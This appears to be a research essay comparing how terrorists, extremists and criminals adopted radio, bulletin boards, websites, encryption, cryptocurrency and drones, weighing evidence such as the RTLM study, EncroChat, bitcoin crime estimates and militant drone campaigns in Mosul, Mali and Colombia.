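RTLM went on air in July 1993 with backers close to Rwanda's president, and The Journalist's Resource calls it a key media outlet for the Hutu-led government. It encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of April to July 1994, in which Hutu extremists killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The station's ties to the government make exclusion, profit and a lone enthusiast's interest poor explanations for its use of radio.

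RTLM is still important to this history because an economist was able to estimate how much violence it caused. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared the number of people later prosecuted for genocide in villages with better and worse reception. Hills block radio signals, so two otherwise similar villages could have very different reception. But hills can also slow a militia's travel, so the comparison is fair only if the effect of reception can be separated from other effects of the terrain.

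Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 percent of the overall violence, to RTLM. He also found that its broadcasts drew people into militia violence in neighbouring villages, and that these spillovers caused more of the militia violence than the direct effect did. If RTLM raised violence in villages that couldn't hear it, simply comparing villages with and without reception would understate its total effect.

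*Propaganda and Conflict*, an earlier draft by Yanagizawa, attributed about 9 percent of the deaths, or at least 45,000 Tutsi deaths, to the station. This total counts victims, so it isn't comparable to the later version's count of killers. The draft also estimated that complete radio coverage raised violence in a village by 65 to 77 percent, which is consistent with a national share of 9 percent if most villages had poor reception.

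A later criticism is that the study measured whether people could receive RTLM, not whether they listened. Without knowing local listening habits, a researcher can't be confident that reception is a good proxy for listening. If reception were just a noisy measure of listening, the estimate would usually be too low. The criticism is more serious if hardly anyone in the covered villages listened, because something else about those villages would then have to explain the extra violence. Even if the estimate is correct, about 90 percent of the violence had other causes. The study is still much better evidence of an effect on violence than exists for any other case in the table.

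### Bulletin boards

A bulletin board system was a computer, often in somebody's home, that people could reach by modem to read and leave messages. Louis Beam, the best-known pioneer of white supremacist boards, announced his Aryan Nations Liberty Net in spring 1984, but George Dietz, who published neo-Nazi literature in West Virginia, seems to have opened his own board slightly earlier. Tom Metzger, another white supremacist leader, followed in 1985, and his network soon became more popular than both, according to a New York Times history reprinted in the NZ Herald.

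All three were well ahead of the public, since few Americans owned a computer then, let alone a modem. An Apple IIe starter system cost $1,260 in 1983, and Beam needed a year to get his slow, text-only service running (Hoffman and Ware, 2024, *Online Extremism Is Decades in the Making*).

He also had to persuade his own side. In 1982 he drove 800 kilometres to Arkansas to show a Commodore 64 to an armed commune called the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord (CSA). Its members were loggers, mechanics and builders. Kerry Noble, the second-in-command, told him, "This is never going to fly."

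The movement had practical reasons to want such a system. *Online Hate* (Winter, 2019) recounts that Dietz had been mailing neo-Nazi publications to European countries that banned much of it, and saw his board as a way around postal controls. In August 1984 a flyer in Canada advertised access through Liberty Net to texts that were illegal there. Beam also faced growing legal pressure at home. *Founding Fathers of the Modern American Neo-Nazi Movement* (Lewis and Ingram, 2023) describes how a federal court barred his Texas Klan from paramilitary training in 1982. He favoured "leaderless resistance", in which small cells act without a headquarters that police could infiltrate, and he needed a way for the cells to communicate.

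One small movement set up three boards in about a year, which is hard to attribute to a single enthusiast. But need can't be the whole explanation either, because the CSA faced the same enemies and its second-in-command dismissed the idea. The movement seems to have adopted early out of need, with personal enthusiasm determining which of its members did so.

In 1985 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organisation, warned that extremist groups were using computers to spread racist propaganda. According to JTA's *ADL Report Shows That Extremist Groups Are Using Computer Technology*, the ADL feared the effect on impressionable young computer users, but saw "little evidence to suggest a great leap forward" in the spread of such propaganda. In *The Web of Hate*, the ADL analyst David Hoffman (1996) judged that extremists' first attempt to use computers this way had floundered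 because equipment and long-distance calls were expensive and software was primitive.

Hoffman and Ware say Liberty Net arguably marked the beginning of terrorists' use of digital communications for everything from recruitment to carrying out operations. But Winter thinks printed material and physical meetings mattered more in that period, and that apart from Stormfront, the American far right did not exploit the internet quickly, effectively or widely. Both views can be right if Liberty Net came first but never became very effective.

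The evidence linking Liberty Net to violence is weak. The board listed enemies and awarded points for assassinations. Lewis and Ingram report that members of The Order, a terrorist group that robbed armoured cars and murdered the radio host Alan Berg in June 1984, shopped for computers so they could connect to it. But The Order had formed in 1983, before Liberty Net existed, and took its inspiration from a printed novel, *The Turner Diaries*.

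CREST cites Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, as evidence of Beam's impact, noting that he owned two Commodore 64s in his youth. But the computer was common among teenagers, and nobody knows whether McVeigh ever visited Liberty Net. McVeigh's lawyer said his client had read Beam's essay on leaderless resistance, but the essay circulated on paper for years before Beam put it online in 1992, so Beam could have influenced McVeigh without either of them using a computer.

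### The first websites

Don Black, a former Klan leader, learned to use computers in federal prison while serving time for plotting to overthrow the government of Dominica. He launched the Stormfront website in March 1995 according to the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which monitors American hate groups, or in May according to David Hoffman. About 24 million adults in the United States and Canada, roughly one in nine, used the internet around that time, according to one estimate that some statisticians disputed.

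David Hoffman thought the web appealed to extremists because it gave them control. They had been using television talk shows, where opponents shouted back, and open discussion groups, where critics followed them. On their own websites, nobody could interrupt them. Their earlier exclusion was milder than a ban, since they could get on television but couldn't decide how they appeared.

In SPLC's *Harvard Law School Librarian Discusses Cyberhate*, David Goldman, who had monitored hate sites for six years, recalled people saying in 1996 that the internet was the greatest thing ever to happen to hate. Former Klansman David Duke expected the internet to bring about a white revolution. By 2001 Goldman thought everyone had been "a bit naïve". In his view, hate sites had become brochures that excited people who were already committed, and email did more to draw people together.

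In SPLC's *Media Attention to Extremist Groups Online Gleans Supporters*, Chip Berlet, a researcher on the far right, said the internet had not been very successful at recruiting members for established organisations, but had helped more alienated young white men to direct their anger at Jews or black people. If he was right, counting members would miss much of the effect, which would also be difficult to measure any other way. However, some experts the SPLC consulted thought that websites did help recruitment, and cited a handful of cases.

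Stormfront did eventually grow large. Winter reports 11,000 members in 2003 and more than 133,000 registered users in 2008, of whom only about 20,000 were known to post actively. Most of that growth came eight years or more after the launch, when ordinary people had come online and the site had become a busy discussion forum. Registered users aren't necessarily followers, because opponents and curious people can also sign up.

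Winter's history contains one good test of whether exclusion drove adoption. He says the far right used the early internet more in Europe and Canada, where laws against hate speech were stricter, often to republish American material. The need explanation predicts this pattern. American law protected publishers whose readers lived elsewhere, so a site's location doesn't show whose need it met. A 2003 count that placed 2,500 of 4,000 hate sites in the United States therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation.

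Jihadist groups and their supporters were on the web soon after Stormfront. The Lebanese group Hezbollah had a site by about 1996. Around the same time, Azzam Publications, based in London, began publishing English-language reports on the wars in Bosnia and Chechnya. Gabriel Weimann, who studies terrorists' use of media, found that about half of the 30 organisations on the American list of foreign terrorist groups had websites in 1998, and that nearly all terrorist groups did by 2000.

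Weimann's 1998 figure is unusually informative because the official list gives the total number of groups, a count that is missing for most technologies. Violent groups were not slow to get online, although a group needs only one member who can build a web page. They mostly used the internet for publicity and fundraising. Islamic State's virtual plotters, who guided attackers over the internet, came about two decades after the first easy-to-use web browsers.

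## Who took up encryption and cryptocurrency first?

Radio and the web helped excluded groups reach strangers. Encryption helps people hide their messages, and cryptocurrency lets them pay one another without a bank. Criminals want both at least as much as militants do, so these technologies allow a fairer comparison between people who adopt technology for profit and those who adopt it for a cause.

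End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message can't read it, though it may still know who wrote to whom and when. A public blockchain is a record of every payment in a currency, which many computers store and anyone can read. It lists accounts as strings of letters and numbers rather than names, so a payer stays anonymous only until somebody links the account to them.

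Encryption suits people who want a private conversation and can trust the person they are talking to. People who need money from distant strangers can use a public blockchain if they accept that it keeps a permanent record of the payments.

### Hackers before mafias

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. In 1997 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning and William Baugh, a former FBI official, asked investigators which criminals were using such tools. They reported in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the hackers and paedophiles in their cases mostly had the skill to install PGP themselves. Most of the investigators had not yet seen much encryption among large organised crime groups, which found it laborious and thought they were already fairly safe from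 the police. However, the Cali cartel encrypted phone calls, and Dutch gangs hired hackers to help them encrypt stored data.

The survey also covers terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had encrypted files, and so did Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. Police seized their computers in 1995, only four years after PGP came out. Some terrorists therefore used encryption before most mafias did.

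Encryption did these early users little good. Investigators got into the encrypted files of both Yousef and Aum Shinrikyo, and they could have convicted Yousef without his files. Suspects often handed over the key, left it on a disk or chose a guessable password. The FBI's forensic team encountered encryption in 5 to 6 percent of its 2,000 computer cases in 1996, but Denning and Baugh heard of only a few investigations that encryption had derailed. It did cause delays, sometimes of years, and a few agencies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars opening files.

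The survey probably understates how well encryption could hide criminals, because those who hid well enough never became cases. It also left out classified investigations. Still, its main forecast was good. Denning and Baugh expected many criminals to use whatever encryption came built into popular products rather than bother installing something extra.

### From Mujahideen Secrets to ordinary apps

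In 2007 the Global Islamic Media Front, a pro-al-Qaeda propaganda outlet, released Mujahideen Secrets, an encryption program for Windows. The existing program PGP was free and much better tested, but some jihadists distrusted Western software and liked having a program of their own.

Only jihadists used the program, and its messages carried a heading with its name, so anyone who intercepted one could tell that the sender was probably a jihadist without decrypting it. The program also couldn't protect users from informants. Anwar al-Awlaki, the al-Qaeda preacher, used it to correspond with Morten Storm, a Danish convert who was informing for Western intelligence services.

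Supporters of al-Qaeda and Islamic State released several more programs in 2013, but by 2015 many jihadists had moved to Telegram, WhatsApp and other ordinary apps. These apps were easier to use, and jihadists didn't stand out among their hundreds of millions of users.

Islamic State's virtual plotters relied on encrypted messaging apps. According to *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, these plotters took over most of what a physical terrorist network used to do, including choosing targets, advising on timing and giving emotional support. In May 2015 two men attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas. James Comey, then director of the FBI, later told senators that one of them had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas on the morning of the attack, and that the FBI couldn't read any of them. In 2016 Rachid Kassim, who was in Islamic State's territory, used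 Telegram to encourage and advise attackers in France.

This operational use came only about two years after free encrypted messaging became common on phones, whereas Mujahideen Secrets came 16 years after PGP. The shorter lag fits the view that violent groups adopt a technology quickly once a product is easy to use.

Encryption's contribution is harder to judge. Police shot both Garland attackers dead before they killed anyone, whereas attackers in contact with Kassim murdered a police couple and a priest. The plotters also depended on living where Western police couldn't arrest them, and *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* counts a safe haven among the main conditions for success. Remote plotting declined as Islamic State lost its territory and air strikes killed its best-known plotters, even though the apps remained available.

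### EncroChat

Organised criminals also began paying others to do the work that had put them off encryption in the 1990s. EncroChat sold modified phones for about €1,000 each and charged around €1,500 for six months of service. By 2020 it had some 60,000 users, and European police believed a large share were criminals.

French police found the company's servers in Roubaix, in northern France. In spring 2020, they and Dutch colleagues used the servers to install message-copying software on customers' phones. The encryption between the phones still worked, but the police were reading the messages on the phones themselves. For more than two months, they watched drug deals and murder plots develop. In June, the company noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away. By mid-2023, according to Europol, the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests and the seizure or freezing of nearly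 €900 million.

EncroChat failed all at once because every customer depended on the same company. Suppose 1,000 gangs each run their own system, and police break into one in twenty of those systems every year. They catch about 50 gangs in the first year, and the other 950 carry on. If all 1,000 gangs share one service with the same yearly risk, nothing happens in most years, but there is a 40 percent chance that police will be reading everyone's messages within ten years.

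Sharing a service probably also raises the risk. Police will spend far more on breaking into a service with thousands of criminal customers than on one gang's phones. Courts may also find it easier to approve an operation against a service that few honest people use. An attack on all of WhatsApp's users would be much harder to justify.

Many criminals who lost a secure phone service looked for another. Some chose ANOM, which the FBI was secretly running. By the time police revealed the operation in June 2021, ANOM had sold about 12,000 devices and police had made more than 800 arrests. The phones made encryption easy for buyers who had once found it too much work, but those buyers had to trust the service without a good way to check who was behind it.

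### Silk Road and ransomware

Criminals used digital money before bitcoin existed. According to *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, in 2007 the US Secret Service shut down e-gold, a company-run digital currency, because of money laundering and other crime. Bitcoin, which started in January 2009, had no company that authorities could shut down.

Ross Ulbricht opened Silk Road, an online market for drugs and other illegal goods, in 2011, two years after bitcoin's launch. Few shops accepted bitcoin at the time, and one coin cost about a dollar. Buyers reached the site through Tor, a network that hides a computer's location, and the site held their payment until the goods arrived. Customers rated sellers, as they do on eBay. *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin* (Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, 2019) compares bitcoin's role in this trade to PayPal's role on eBay.

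Silk Road came into routine use within months of its launch. The FBI closed it in October 2013, but other markets soon took its place. By 2017 AlphaBay, one of the largest, listed more than 350,000 items. Several operators of the new markets disappeared with the money they were holding for customers.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is two decades older than bitcoin. In 1989 an early version told victims to mail money to a box in Panama, which was slow and not very practical for the extortionist. The lack of a better payment method held the crime back. CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, accepted bitcoin as well as prepaid vouchers, and bitcoin later became the usual way to pay. By 2025 a single ransomware group, Akira, was taking in $150 million a year, according to the *2026 Crypto Crime Report* from TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency for companies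 and governments.

### The far right and Hamas

In August 2017 white supremacists rallied in Charlottesville, Virginia, and one of them drove a car into a crowd of counter-protesters, killing a woman. PayPal and other payment firms then closed the accounts of many far-right groups. Within days an unknown donor sent 14.88 bitcoin, worth about $60,000, to Andrew Anglin, who ran the neo-Nazi website The Daily Stormer. The amount combines two numbers that neo-Nazis use as slogans.

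Exclusion seems the best explanation for the far right's adoption of bitcoin, but the timing fits only if exclusion includes the expectation of being excluded. Anglin had been taking bitcoin since about 2014, and the white nationalist Richard Spencer called it the currency of the alt-right five months before Charlottesville. Some far-right figures had already lost accounts by then, and others could see that they might lose theirs. Ideology may also have helped, since people who distrusted banks and central banks had another reason to like bitcoin.

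Bitcoin replaced only part of what these groups had lost. Most of their supporters found it harder to use than a card, so the groups depended on a few committed donors. In December 2020 one French programmer sent about $500,000 in bitcoin to 22 far-right recipients. Researchers identified him within weeks by tracing the payments.

Jihadists took up cryptocurrency later. In 2014 a teenager in Virginia explained online how Islamic State's supporters might donate bitcoin, but the first known appeal by a terrorist organisation came in 2016, from the media wing of a jihadist group in Gaza. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* records that the appeal raised 0.929 bitcoin, then worth $540.

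Hamas's armed wing, the al-Qassam Brigades, made a more serious attempt to raise cryptocurrency in January 2019. At first it gave every donor the same address, which made the payments easy to trace. It then set up a website that gave each donor a new address, and assured donors that their money couldn't be traced. American agents still traced it, and in August 2020 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized 150 accounts that handled money for the brigades. Agents had also taken over one of the group's websites and secretly run it, so donations intended for Hamas went to the US government.

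Donations rose during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, and Israel ordered further seizures. In April 2023 the brigades asked supporters to stop sending bitcoin because donors risked prosecution. The brigades had improved their methods over four years, much as the trial-and-error explanation predicts, but investigators had improved theirs faster.

### What a permanent record gives the police

A blockchain lets investigators look back at every payment since the currency began, including those made before they suspected anyone, whereas a wiretap only captures what happens after police install it. In 2012 James Zhong stole about 50,000 bitcoin from Silk Road. Nine years later, federal agents found most of the coins, then worth more than $3 billion, in his house. Investigators also used the blockchain to catch two federal agents who had stolen bitcoin while investigating Silk Road.

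Burns Koven (2026) told a US Senate committee that blockchain data could reveal the main parts of a fraud operation's supply chain and help identify the people behind it. Her employer, Chainalysis, sells such analysis, but the court cases support much of what she said.

Police can learn even more from companies that keep customer records, as companies that host AI models do. When German and Swiss authorities closed Cryptomixer, a service that blended customers' coins to hide where they came from, they took about 12 terabytes of internal data, according to TRM Labs. American investigators arrested the operator of a cash-for-crypto business, then secretly kept it running to map its customers. In both cases, criminals had used a specialist to hide their payments, and that specialist became the best source of evidence, as EncroChat had been for messages.

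Tracing cryptocurrency has limits. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, followed money from Hydra Market, a large darknet market, to exchanges that didn't check their customers' identities. Once the money mixed with other customers' money at those exchanges, it became practically untraceable. Even when investigators can trace stolen money, they may not be able to recover it, particularly if a government stole it.

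### How much bitcoin activity was illegal?

The public record also lets outsiders estimate how much of a technology's use is criminal, which nobody could do for radio. In the best-known attempt, Foley and colleagues used all bitcoin transactions from January 2009 to April 2017.

The study first grouped bitcoin addresses into users. Spending from an address requires its private key, so if addresses A and B fund the same payment, they probably belong to one person. If B and C later fund another payment together, C belongs to that person as well. The study then identified users with known links to crime, including 1,016 whose bitcoin police had seized, about six million who had dealt with one of 17 darknet markets, and 448 more who had posted addresses in darknet forums. These made up 6 percent of all users but took part in about a third of transactions.

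They used two methods to estimate how many illegal users they had missed. In the first, they put the known users in an illegal group and everyone else in a legal group, then moved anyone who traded disproportionately with the other group into that group, repeating this until nobody moved. In the second, they looked for behaviour typical of illegal users, such as paying services to disguise their transactions, and allowed for the fact that police don't catch offenders at random.

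The results linked 26 percent of users, 46 percent of transactions and 23 percent of dollar value to illegal activity, or about $76 billion a year. The share of transactions is twice the share of value because illegal users, like shoppers, made more but smaller payments than investors tend to make.

Makarov and Schoar found that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3 percent of volume, far less than the earlier estimate. In a 2022 presentation, they put the illegal part at $2.4 billion in 2020. They argue that the earlier method greatly overstates crime because it counts spurious activity, and they estimate that 90 percent of the volume on the blockchain has no economic meaning. Many bitcoin users pass money through long chains of their own addresses to hide it, and when an illegal user does this, the method can mistake each address for another illegal user.

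The sorting rule was also rather loose. The known illegal users accounted for about 32 percent of transactions at the start, so someone who made 40 percent of their transactions with that group could be moved into it, even though most were with other people.

Much of the disagreement, however, is about what to divide by. Foley and colleagues excluded exchanges because they wanted to measure the illegal share of trade in goods. Makarov and Schoar included them, and attributed 75 percent of real volume since 2015 to exchanges and similar businesses. If illegal payments were 23 percent of the remaining quarter, they would be about 6 percent of the total. This estimate is rough because it mixes two datasets, but it closes most of the gap between 23 percent and 3 percent.

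Makarov and Schoar's figure may be too low, since it can include only the criminals they had identified. Foley and his co-authors missed some crime too, because their sample came mainly from darknet markets and contained little information about ransomware, theft or money laundering.

The illegal share of bitcoin activity fell after 2016 as public interest in bitcoin grew, although the amount of illegal activity kept rising. This trend matters more than the size of the share for determining who came first, because a falling share is what we would expect if criminals were over-represented among early users and the general public joined later.

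### Who receives illicit cryptocurrency now

TRM Labs estimates that illicit accounts received $158 billion in 2025, up from $64.5 billion in 2024. The 2025 total was 1.2 percent of the cryptocurrency activity TRM Labs could attribute. Asia Times reports a similar total from Chainalysis, at least $154 billion, and *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) reports Chainalysis's figure for the share as below 1 percent. The table uses TRM Labs' figures but leaves out some categories, so its rows don't add up to the total.

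| Recipients | Received | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned entities and countries | $93 billion in 2025 | $72 billion through A7A5, a Russian coin tied to the rouble |
| Fraudsters | $35 billion in 2025 | $12 billion of this comes from public complaints that TRM Labs has not verified |
| Online drug sellers | $3.4 billion in 2025 | Half went to darknet markets, mostly Russian-language ones |
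| Thieves who hacked crypto businesses and users | $2.87 billion in 2025 | North Korea took $1.92 billion |
| Islamic State Khorasan, the group's Afghan branch | Hundreds of thousands of dollars over several years | Only the addresses TRM Labs has identified |

Much of the increase came from one Russian coin, A7A5. Without it, the 2025 total would be about $86 billion, a third more than in 2024 rather than two and a half times as much. TRM Labs thinks that about 34 percent of the coin's trading volume was artificial, and that some of its use was ordinary trade by sanctioned businesses. A sanctioned company paying a supplier isn't comparable to a fraudster stealing a pensioner's savings, so the total is a poor measure of harm.

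The estimates also change a great deal after publication. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the firm's 2023 estimate from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion as it identified more accounts. Transparency International U.S. (2026) advises readers to treat such private estimates as directional, which seems right. But fraudsters receive so much more than Islamic State Khorasan that no plausible revision would reverse their order. Even if the group received a million dollars a year, that would be less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the total.

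Estimates can also be too high. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, news reports said that Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, had raised $93 million in cryptocurrency over two years. Elliptic, the tracing firm whose data the reports relied on, said there was no evidence that the group had raised anything close to that. Some of the accounts belonged to brokers who also moved money for other customers.

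Groups with a state sponsor use cryptocurrency on a larger scale. According to Garcia, Chainalysis found that Iran's Revolutionary Guard and its allied groups had moved more than $2 billion, and that Hezbollah, Hamas and Yemen's Houthis were using cryptocurrency on an unprecedented scale. TRM Labs traced direct transfers of more than $10 million from an exchange linked to the Guard to a financier whom the United States lists as a terrorist, many times what it has found for Islamic State Khorasan over several years. In June 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned four Iranian exchanges, alleging among other things that they had helped finance terrorism, as described in Orrick's *OFAC sanctions largest Iranian digital asset exchanges for alleged terror finance* (2026).

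Profit-seekers adopted cryptocurrency first, and terrorists came late. Drug dealers were using bitcoin routinely in 2011 and extortionists in 2013, while the first known terrorist appeal for it came in 2016. The far right came in between and had been accepting donations since about 2014. Terrorists' use stayed small only among groups without a state behind them. Even small sums can matter to these groups, because attacks are cheap. Islamic State Khorasan's transfers ranged from $100 to $15,000, and the group used some of the money to fund attacks.

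Encryption fits the claim less well. Yousef and Aum Shinrikyo were using it when most large crime groups still thought it too much trouble. Criminals had a clear financial reason to start taking payment in cryptocurrency, but less reason to encrypt their messages while they thought the police weren't listening.

### The 2019 forecast

In November 2019, *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* predicted that over the next five years violent groups would not fully overcome the obstacles to using cryptocurrency. It gave five reasons they rarely used it: the public ledger exposed them, large transfers attracted attention, few people accepted cryptocurrency where the groups operated, acquiring a large sum might take several purchases, and sharing access to a group's funds invited theft by its own members.

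The forecast was broadly right for groups that had to raise their own money. Exposure was the main obstacle to Hamas's public appeal for money, which ended within the five years. The study had also allowed that some groups might give up cryptocurrency altogether.

Other obstacles shrank sooner than the study implied. Stablecoins, whose issuers tie their value to an ordinary currency, became widely available through brokers and removed the risk of sudden price falls. Large transfers also stood out less as the market grew much bigger. The exchange that TRM Labs linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard handled about $620 million for the Guard in 2024 alone. A forecast that treated all violent groups alike would have missed this, because a state sponsor can provide an exchange, customers and protection from police.

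The study also predicted that more anonymous currencies such as Monero would make cryptocurrency more useful to violent groups. Yet almost all the Islamic State Khorasan accounts that TRM Labs identified used Tether, a traceable dollar stablecoin that its issuer can freeze. The group seems to have cared more about being able to spend the money than about hiding it. But TRM Labs' estimate covers five public blockchains and leaves out Monero, so TRM Labs was least likely to find any terrorists who chose more anonymous currencies.

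## Who took up drones first, and what set them apart?

Drones are the best-measured of these technologies because their use in attacks is hard to hide. An armed drone leaves wreckage and witnesses, and the militant group that flew it often publishes the video, whereas a group can hide an encrypted message or a bitcoin donation. Some governments count the attacks, and two researchers have compared the groups that fly drones with the much larger number that don't.

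Militant drone use is usually said to have developed in stops and starts. According to Dass, the terrorism researchers Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Don Rassler think it advances in bursts, which other groups then copy. They borrow from punctuated equilibrium, the theory in evolutionary biology that species change little for long periods and then a great deal in a short time. In their account, militants experimented sparsely from the 1990s to 2014, Islamic State produced a burst from 2014 to 2018, and a plateau followed until about 2024. In 2025 they forecast that the war in Ukraine would set off the next burst.

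### Pioneers with a state behind them

Violent groups wanted drones long before they could do much with them. Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to weaponise one in 1994. The Colombian army found nine in a FARC guerrilla camp in 2002, according to *Off the Shelf*, a survey by a political scientist and a sociologist at Texas Tech University (Chávez and Swed, 2020). Rezwan Ferdaus, an American, planned to fly explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol by drone. An aeronautics expert later called the idea "kind of a joke", and Ferdaus had confided in FBI agents posing as al-Qaeda members.

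Hezbollah got further, and its first experience of drones was having them used against it. The drone-guided Israeli airstrike of 1992 killed its leader. By 1997 Hezbollah had reportedly intercepted unprotected video from Israeli drones, which it used to ambush a commando unit, killing 12 soldiers. Its own drone programme probably began soon afterwards, with aircraft and expertise from Iran. The 2004 flight over northern Israel lasted half an hour at most and produced a grainy video, which Hezbollah released as proof of its reach.

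Haugstvedt (2024) dates the earliest recorded armed drone attack by a violent non-state actor to 2006, when Hezbollah launched three drones during its war with Israel. Israeli forces shot down all three. Hamas members were discussing model aircraft on internet forums by early 2003, but the group lost people and workshops to Israeli operations and did not send drones into Israel until 2014. It sent at least two, and Israeli forces intercepted them.

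Iran's support continued. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), a record of military-grade drone transfers since 1995 compiled by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen and Palestinian Islamic Jihad among the recipients of Iranian drones built to crash into their targets. Chávez and Swed found that the only non-state users of military-grade drones were Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all backed by Iran. The capacity explanation therefore works well at this stage, if capacity includes a sponsor's support.

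Libyan rebels were an early exception. In 2011, after NATO refused to share its aerial images, they bought a small commercial drone from a Canadian company, and a Canadian veteran brought it to them in a backpack. A man with a stake in the company said the rebels needed barely a day's training. They used the drone to find enemy positions on their advance to Tripoli. They needed a drone urgently, no state had supplied one, and they could buy one commercially.

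### What the consumer drone changed

Chávez and Swed write in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones* that only groups with more capacity could adopt drones before about 2013. After that, they write, rapidly improving commercial models made drones accessible to terrorists, rebels, cartels and criminal syndicates of all kinds. Their 2020 dataset, which includes commercial drones, lists 40 groups across every continent except Antarctica.

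Islamic State was the most important of the newcomers. Chávez and Swed date its first drones to 2013 and say that it used them only to watch and film for about two years. By the spring of 2017 it was carrying out 60 to 100 armed drone attacks a month. A surgeon in Mosul estimated that the drones injured at least ten people a day, which would mean three to five injuries per attack. The American general Raymond Thomas said that the group had 70 drones in the air over the city on one day that year.

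Hardly anyone could have run that campaign, even though the drone was available to any buyer. Islamic State held Mosul, with its factories and universities. A central committee oversaw its drone work and standardised munitions, and the group bought drones and other components from at least 16 companies in seven countries. The US Treasury found that one front company had been involved in deals for more than $500,000 of drone equipment in the first half of 2016. The cheap drone removed the barrier to first use, but routine armed use still required money, territory and specialists, which are most of what a small state has.

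*Miniature Menace*, an article by the 960th Cyberspace Wing on a US Air Force Reserve website, argues that Boko Haram in Nigeria could have benefited greatly from drones but never built the international network it needed to import them and overcome the other obstacles. But Chávez and Swed found that the group was using some drones for surveillance by 2020, so its difficulty was in getting beyond first use.

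### Was there a plateau?

Between 2018 and 2024 most groups that flew drones copied what Islamic State had already done. The Houthis were an exception, because with Iranian help they developed drones that could travel well over a thousand kilometres. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small commercial drones to knock out cameras and observation towers along the Gaza border. The drones were not new technology, but the attacks delayed Israel's response and helped Hamas fighters get through.

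The most advanced techniques available to groups without a sponsor changed little in these years, so by that measure they were a plateau. But the number of users kept growing, especially in Africa. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) dates the first use by armed groups there to roughly 2020 and counts at least nine affected countries five years later. When late adopters catch up with a pioneer, an army facing drones for the first time sees rapid change even if the pioneer's techniques have barely advanced.

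The idea of bursts is also hard to test, because almost any uneven history can be divided in hindsight into quiet and busy periods, and one earlier burst is a small sample. The forecast about Ukraine is more valuable because it was made in advance.

### Learning from Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have used drones on a far larger scale than in any earlier war. Much of the killing is done with first-person-view drones, small racing models that pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. They are fast, agile and cost a few hundred dollars. Both armies also use versions controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't stop. The 2025 forecast was that militants would watch this online and copy it, and that they would be able to fly more drones at once, faster and farther.

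This has largely happened in Mali. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist movement in the north, carried out at least 12 armed drone attacks between July 2024 and October 2025, by Dass's count, and had acquired fibre-optic drones. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, had carried out at least 17 since September 2023. In April 2026 the two groups attacked Mali's army and its Russian allies together, and the FLA announced that it had retaken the city of Kidal. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes videos of that offensive that could pass for footage from Ukraine. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) reports that a JNIM ambush on 28 September began with drone strikes, followed by a ground attack, and killed at least four Russians.

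But the Malian rebels did more than watch videos. Kottasová (2026), in *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can*, reported for CNN on experienced Ukrainian drone operators who had moved to the African desert. According to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), which summarises that reporting, about fifteen Ukrainian specialists were training FLA fighters and helping to run operations, and one operator said that Ukrainians had helped to take Kidal. The FLA therefore looks less like a group that copied a distant war and more like Hezbollah in 2004, with a state that has its own reasons to help. (Ukraine had reportedly done something similar in Syria in late 2024, when it sent about 150 first-person-view drones and some 20 operators to the rebels who went on to overthrow Bashar al-Assad.)

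The evidence from Nigeria fits the forecast less well. Islamic State's West Africa Province (ISWAP), which operates there and around Lake Chad, began experimenting with armed drones in 2022 or 2023 and made its first armed drone attack in December 2024, soon after the Islamic State trainers arrived from the Middle East. It used four drones of the older type that carries grenades. ISWAP was catching up with what Islamic State had done in Mosul in 2017, and the war in Ukraine had little visible influence on it.

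Colombia has seen the fastest measured growth in drone attacks. Confirmado's *Los ataques con drones han aumentado un 146 % en Colombia* (2026) cites the official ombudsman's count of 49 attacks between January and May 2025 and 121 in the same months of 2026. The 2026 attacks killed 21 people and wounded 145, an average of one death for nearly every six attacks. A third of the people hit were civilians, although the security forces were the main target, as B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026) notes. By 1 October the year's total had reached 318, according to The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026). That is about 35 a month, roughly half the low estimate for Islamic State's peak, though Colombia's figure covers several rival groups.

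Some of the rise in drone attacks reflects a more violent year. EFE's *Más territorio y más drones* (2026) reports on a study by the Colombian think tank Fundación Ideas para la Paz, which found that attacks on the security forces had grown by 62 percent and drone attacks by 132 percent. If the two figures cover the same period, there were about 43 percent more drone attacks than the increase in fighting alone would explain. That is a large shift towards drones, but much smaller than the 132 percent rise suggests. We also can't tell from the counts where the fighters learned to use drones. The rise came after the war in Ukraine began and may owe something to it, but it may owe more to cheaper drones and collapsed peace talks.

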